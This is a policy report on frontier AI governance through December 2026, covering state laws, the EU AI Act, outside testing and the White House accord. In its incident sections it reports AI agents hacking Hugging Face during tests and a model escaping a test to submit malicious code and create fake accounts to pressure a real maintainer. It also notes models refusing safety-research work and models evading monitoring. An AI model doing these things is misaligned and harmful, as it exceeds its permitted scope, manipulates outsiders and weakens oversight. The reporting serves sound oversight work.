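# Government Regulation, Joint Research and an International Treaty as Responses to Advanced AI

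## The three proposed responses and the terms they use

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and in software agents that write code and carry out long tasks on their own. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. People who fear severe harm from these models propose three remedies far more often than any others: national regulation of the developers, a joint research programme to find out what happens inside the models, and a treaty between states. As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier models, and no treaty limits the development of AI.

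The harms in question are fairly specific. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier models. All the US state bills among them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The European rules are broader and include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

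Under regulation, a state sets rules that companies must follow. A legislature decides which developers the law covers, usually by the computation or money used to build their models or by their revenue, and requires them to take steps such as publishing a safety plan, reporting accidents or letting an outsider test a model. The aim is to keep companies from risking other people's safety just because their competitors do. But a national law reaches only the companies that operate or sell in that country, and a regulator can enforce only standards that somebody knows how to check.

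Joint research is supposed to supply that knowledge. Scientists would study how models produce their behaviour and how to make them safe, with money and access from governments and developers. The results would not oblige anyone to act, but they could prevent honest mistakes in which a company releases a model, or an official approves it, because neither could see what was wrong with it.

A treaty binds states, which must then bind their companies by domestic law. It addresses a problem that no country can solve alone. A government might well prefer slower, more careful development but fear that a rival will use the delay to get ahead.

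All three responses had already appeared in May 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short text by three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It suggested that major governments set up a project for existing efforts to join, or that everyone agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. It also called for an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and restrict their deployment. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then write it into their own rules. The text defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, and called the problem of making it safe "an open research question". It argued against stopping development altogether, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime"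 and even that might fail. This objection is also relevant to milder treaties, since any limit on development requires some way to detect breaches.

### How developers train a model

A model starts out as a set of random numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called weights or parameters. These scale the signals that pass between the units of a neural network, and so determine how the network turns an input into an output. The developer trains the model by running text through the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts each weight to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

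OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened the result to a phone's auto-complete on a far larger scale. In a further stage, which Altman (2023) described in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, people give feedback on the model's responses, and more training moves the weights towards the kind of response they prefer. Developers have since added a great deal of training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

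A model's finished weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and remove its developer's safeguards. For this reason, nearly all the frameworks in the CSIS comparison call for developers to protect the weights from theft.

Developers can't tell what a frontier model will do by reading its code. When a bank's software rejects a payment, a programmer can look for the line responsible. A frontier model's code describes the shape of the network and the training procedure, and it would look much the same whether the model turned out honest or deceptive. The difference lies in the weights, which nobody chose individually. Developers therefore learn what a model can do mainly by trying it out, and they can easily miss something they did not think to try.

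The best-known statement of this problem is a campaign letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which described systems that "not even their creators" can understand, predict or reliably control. A few months later, 28 governments and the European Union also accepted, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the capabilities of the most advanced models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The problem has persisted as models have become more capable. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the news agency AP, for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

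A model can also do useful work, or damage, before the public sees it. According to Altman, OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release, and developers now use their newest models in-house as programmers and research assistants. A developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. A rule that takes effect only when a product goes on sale does not cover it.

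Internal deployment matters most when the systems are used for AI research. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, with progressively less human work. Each generation would be better than the last at designing the next. The Los Angeles Times describes a prevailing theory among American developers that the first company to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a model able to do any intellectual task a human can, would start this process and leave its competitors behind. The process could also cause humans to lose understanding or control of AI. Companies that accept both claims have a strong motive to hurry despite having strong reason to think it dangerous, and much of the case for outside intervention rests on the suspicion that they will.

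### Measuring a training run

A law has to separate frontier models from ordinary ones, preferably before anyone has finished building them. Most laws do it with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) For a standard language model there is a simple estimate, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls the standard approximation:

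FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The network multiplies a signal by each parameter and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar training budget, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Both figures are below the 10^26 threshold in California's law but above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, beyond which Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes "high impact capabilities". A developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold with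 400 billion parameters.

Developers can also calculate the figure from their hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. One worked example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for six weeks. An outsider who knows how many chips a data centre holds can therefore estimate a rough upper limit on what its owner could have trained there.

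Counting training computation is more complicated than the formula suggests. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% and wants developers to include the computation used to generate private synthetic data (text that another model produced for use in training), including discarded samples. It excludes experiments that only taught the staff something, as well as the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities a developer passes on to a smaller one. A small model can therefore owe much of its skill to computation that never appears in its total. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* counts only those active ones. If our 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its estimate would drop to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold. Compute is thus a rough measure of capability, and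 thresholds based on it date quickly. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass a European threshold conceived in 2023.

### From the 2023 warnings to December 2026

The public argument began in earnest with the Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

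Some leaders of AI companies asked for regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems, as PBS reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). In his written testimony for the same hearing, he described a little less strict a rule, with "licensing or registration requirements" for systems above a threshold of capability.

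In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both backed the resulting declaration, which promised support for an international network of research on frontier AI safety but set no binding limits. On the summit's second day, the UK government (2023) published a separate statement on testing the next generation of models. It had fewer backers: ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers, but not China. A year later the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not restrict the development of AI.

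Attitudes changed in 2025 under Donald Trump's second administration, which saw AI chiefly as a race with China and thought regulation would slow the US down. CSIS traces the shift partly through names. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the summit in Paris that February was called an "AI Action Summit". Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December an executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court. California and New York still passed frontier AI laws that year, though these were much lighter than the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024.

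Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reopened the question in Washington. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic gave it to selected companies and organisations through *Project Glasswing* (2026) so that they could repair their software first. The White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release. The order that followed in June was voluntary, CSIS notes, although CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

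In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the core of the attack to 8–13 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, and its statement, quoted by Cyber Daily, attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including one it had not yet released. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test, so the episode is weak evidence of how its products behave with ordinary customers. It is much stronger evidence that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring of agents during training.

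Since 2 August the EU has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down. He asked for outside evaluators and for a waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Ana Maria Constantin noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026) that Europe had written much of this into law a year earlier. The same month Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, and Trump has spoken of "self-policing".

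AP reported that by 4 December several bills and discussion drafts were circulating in Congress, some with support from both parties. Their proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers had not agreed on which proposals to include in a final law, or whether that law should pre-empt (override) existing state rules.

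## Laws that make developers disclose their safety plans and incidents

Congress is still debating the issue, but three US states and the EU have passed laws on frontier models. The state laws consist almost entirely of disclosure requirements. Developers must write down how they handle severe risks, report on each new model and tell the authorities about serious incidents. They can be fined for lying, failing to disclose or breaking their own written rules.

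California was the first state to pass such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened experts to work out a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The new bill, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. New York's governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and only five legislators voted against it, the Daily Herald reported.

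The state figures below come from the texts of the laws: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code.

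| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company registration January 2027; safety framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
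| Yearly revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

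### Which developers the laws cover

The state laws divide developers into two tiers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started to, is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework.

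The revenue test is meant to exempt small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained one of the best models in the world would not count as large if it sold nothing.

Compute thresholds can also miss capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion active parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models of the time.

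Legislators keep using compute thresholds mostly because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. A capability test would identify dangerous models more accurately, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change the threshold. The department must consider whether developers could apply a new definition in advance and whether outsiders could verify the result.

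The EU has a better arrangement, at least on paper. Models above its threshold are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. CSIS notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models that pose such a risk. This lets officials correct an obvious omission without a new law, though they still have to notice the model first.

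### What developers must publish

The central document is the safety framework, which SB 53 requires to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what protective measures it then applies, how it secures unreleased weights against theft and how it uses outside assessors. The developer also has to address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, through one of the severe harms described earlier, such as helping to create a biological weapon.

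Developers choose what their safety plans say. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither state set a maximum level of risk, so companies have latitude in what they commit to. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

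The main change these laws make is that developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53. A company could previously skip its own tests without legal consequences, but now it risks a penalty. It can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws also give developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, because precise commitments are easier to break.

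The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The "system cards" that developers already publish with new models are enough if they contain this information. Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

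Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous, but it means outsiders must take a good deal on trust.

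The laws are less strict about internal deployment. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report on a model they keep in-house, but every three months large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets them choose another reasonable schedule if they notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois require the regulator to agree to the change.

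The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that European developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. Signatories of the Code send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They publish summaries only where that helps to deal with the risk. This gives the European regulator more information than an American one receives, but may leave the public with less.

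### Incidents and whistleblowers

The deadlines in the table apply only to critical safety incidents, which all three states define in the same narrow way. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

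The state laws may not require anyone to report the sort of near misses from which a regulator could learn most. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or anything like $1 billion in damage from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so under California's definition OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way described above. The same goes for three Claude models that breached real organisations during tests. Anthropic disclosed those breaches on 30 July, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

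The European Code sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face intrusion would most naturally fall under the five-day rule.

A company may also miss an incident or choose to ignore it. California therefore bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues responsible for the issue. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must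 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These protections cover only staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer outside those roles who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois copied most of the scheme, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the AI Office has opened an online inbox where insiders can stay anonymous while reporting in any EU language and answering follow-up questions.

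### Penalties and the first enforcement

Only the attorney general can seek the state penalties listed in the table, which apply to a missing report, a misleading statement or a breach of the company's own framework. The sums are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue, while the European maximum of 3% would be $300 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, however. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws set no clear daily cap on penalties for a continuing violation.

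All three states also left a gap in drafting their laws, which require every frontier developer to report critical incidents but mention only large frontier developers in the penalty clauses. A smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law without facing that fine. Members of the public cannot easily enforce the laws either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and that California's law lets employees sue over retaliation but leaves the civil penalties to the attorney general.

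Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the California system has worked in its first year, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

Europe's enforcement is easier to follow. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission has had since 2 August, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to models and ordering corrective measures. The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Some requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's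 *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In September, after the summer's incidents, a European Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

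If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can also negotiate commitments from the developer and make them legally binding, a procedure that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares to EU competition law. The most severe measures are fines and removal from the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

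The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but did not delay any of the requirements above. One of the postponed rules, which requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027. The package also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

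### Registration and content rules in China

China regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the internet. Developers must prevent many kinds of output, including calls to overthrow the state, and must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, they check their models against a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

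The Measures have no compute threshold and exempt research and internal use, so a modest chatbot may need to register while a far more capable model does not, as long as its developer doesn't offer it to the Chinese public. Chinese officials have real control before release, which the American states lack, but they use it largely to restrict models' output. New York and Illinois will also require large frontier developers to register, but only by providing details such as their owners and contacts. Developers that fail to register will face a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

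### Whether disclosure is enough

Under SB 53, a developer can release a model that it has found to give expert-level help with biological weapons, if it publishes this result accurately and its own framework allows the release. Other laws might apply if somebody were hurt. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewrite removed that ban. CSIS found that legislators also wrote independent evaluation into both SB 53 and RAISE and then took it out.

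Illinois restored part of this with its audit, but the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting rules, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The EU is the exception because it requires developers to reduce the risk itself and lets the Commission order them to do more.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and called the result "foundational but limited". Such a score depends heavily on the choice of principles. The biological weapons example seems to me a stronger objection because it follows directly from the text of the law.

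Defenders of these laws reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good stricter rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation, without halting the development of a valuable technology. This argument is fairly convincing for safety frameworks. Once every large developer's framework has to cover the same ten topics, legislators can compare the frameworks, see which precautions are already common and make those compulsory for everyone. Companies would struggle to call a rule unworkable if most of them already followed it.

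The reply is weaker for incidents. The definition excludes most near misses, and the public summaries arrive slowly, with New York's first due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Models are improving so fast that the evidence may describe systems developers replaced long ago. A lower reporting threshold, closer to the European one, would fix much of this with few drawbacks.

Even under good reporting rules, regulators rely on what companies tell them. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the EU's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

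## Outside testing of models before release

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or audits its safety practices. It can find dangers that the developer missed or withheld, which a disclosure law can't do on its own. So far, American and British evaluators test frontier models only with the developers' permission, but the EU's AI Office can demand access.

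### How a test works

The access a developer gives an evaluator largely determines what the evaluator can find. With ordinary access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers, as any customer can. Better access includes the model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a task) and a version of the model without its safeguards. Studying the weights requires even deeper access.

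Developers put filters around a model to block dangerous requests. Testing the model with the filters on shows what an ordinary user could get out of it, while testing with them off shows what someone could do after bypassing the filters or stealing the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to measure the risk from bypassed filters and stolen weights too, so it switches some filters off and has also given models access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*.

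Evaluators mostly test for the severe harms that the state laws name. They can't ask a model to help build a real biological weapon, so they ask it expert-written questions about laboratory work, or compare how well novices do harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. For cyberattacks, they often use a "capture-the-flag" challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure how well a model can automate AI research, evaluators give it programming and research problems and compare its results with those of human experts.

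Loss of control is harder to test, because the evaluator needs to know what a model will do when nobody has told it to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models work as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, though two Claude models, one of them a pre-release version, often refused to do some of the work.

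These tests have no common pass mark. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology notes that evaluators lack agreed methods for measuring loss of control and recursive self-improvement, and even for cyber and biological capabilities (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Developers set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks and decide how to respond to what evaluators report. A model that crosses a threshold usually gets stronger safeguards.

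A test that finds no dangerous ability is also weaker evidence than a test that finds one. A model that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the evaluator may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody should expect a test to certify a model as "safe", since evaluators learn what to look for from past mistakes.

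### Government, private and embedded evaluators

Governments can do the testing themselves. AISI is part of Britain's science and technology department and gets the models it tests through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has the five agreements mentioned earlier. Taxpayers fund both. A developer can refuse to take part, but it doesn't hire the tester and can't fire it. The developer and the government see the results, and the public sees whatever they publish.

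Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private tester would struggle to obtain. Khan cautions that using it to test models would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI test before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan points out that such a test binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up with them. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter scheme, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

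The second design leaves testing to private evaluators that register with the government. Two of the bills before Congress rely on such independent verification organisations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California's new laws on validating AI auditors, mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), start to set up the system this design needs. Private firms can hire faster and pay better than a government agency, but the developer normally chooses and pays the firm that will judge it.

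Khan doubts that private testing would even be quicker. The industry of assessors would have to start from scratch, and with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, a government team could be both faster and more independent. Making each developer pay for its own audits and tests could also hurt competition, because start-ups would face the cost just as they were trying to reach the frontier. Khan compares it to a tollbooth.

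The third design puts evaluators inside the company, where they can see internal records and unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would send government staff. The closest existing example is the work of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, with Anthropic, which has incidentally helped the company find a breach it had missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found the three breaches of real organisations described earlier. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth breach, from January. The company then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

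Embedded evaluators' contracts can determine what they see and what they may publish. The evaluators also work every day beside the people they are judging. A government can reduce both problems by employing the evaluators itself and giving them a legal right to report to the regulator.

### The voluntary American review

Before Donald Trump signed his executive order of 2 June 2026, some of his officials compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

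The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government systems, leads a classified assessment of how good a model is at hacking. If the model is good enough, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. They might include operators of power grids or banks that need time to repair their software.

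The designation is based only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping make a pathogen would not qualify, and the order sets up no test for loss of control. The review also covers only the top models of American developers, according to people who spoke to Politico, whose report Semafor cites.

The administration finished the detailed framework by the start of August and has kept it secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

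De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may need to review such models before release but objects to the total secrecy. American export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified assessment methods. Model reviews could work the same way, so that developers would know in advance when a review applied to them and the public could at least see which models had been reviewed. Semafor's columnist is less concerned about the secrecy, arguing that there isn't much of a method to hide yet and that the main benefit is to help the government prepare early for what is coming. If that is right, the review is useful for national defence but does little to establish whether a model is safe.

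De Mooy also questions how voluntary the arrangement is. While officials were still drafting the framework, the government used an export control order to shut off Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Companies may well have concluded that cooperating was safer than refusing.

### The White House Accord and its deadline

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

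1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

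In the third layer, the auditor examines the company's controls, so a company could satisfy the Accord without any outsider testing what the model can do. The report goes to the company's own board, and the Accord does not require anyone to show it to the government or the public.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

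Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It met the signatories on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it aims to have held the first board committee review. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are supposed to check, which the companies will write themselves.

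In an October interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, suggested a tougher approach in which auditors would report to boards but officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He said the government would not simply take the companies' word for it. None of the December milestones provides for such a check.

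### The British test that reached real people

The best evidence on what outside tests can show comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, a capture-the-flag challenge. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and the cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute found no real-world harm.

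AISI has since tightened its security and monitoring, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. Private testers have had similar trouble. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) says the firm Irregular provided the misconfigured environment from which Claude models reached real organisations. OpenAI reported the same kind of failure when Irregular tested its models. Any scheme for registering evaluators should therefore assess how well they contain models as well as how well they measure them.

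AISI and Anthropic then investigated why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the model just before the attack and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

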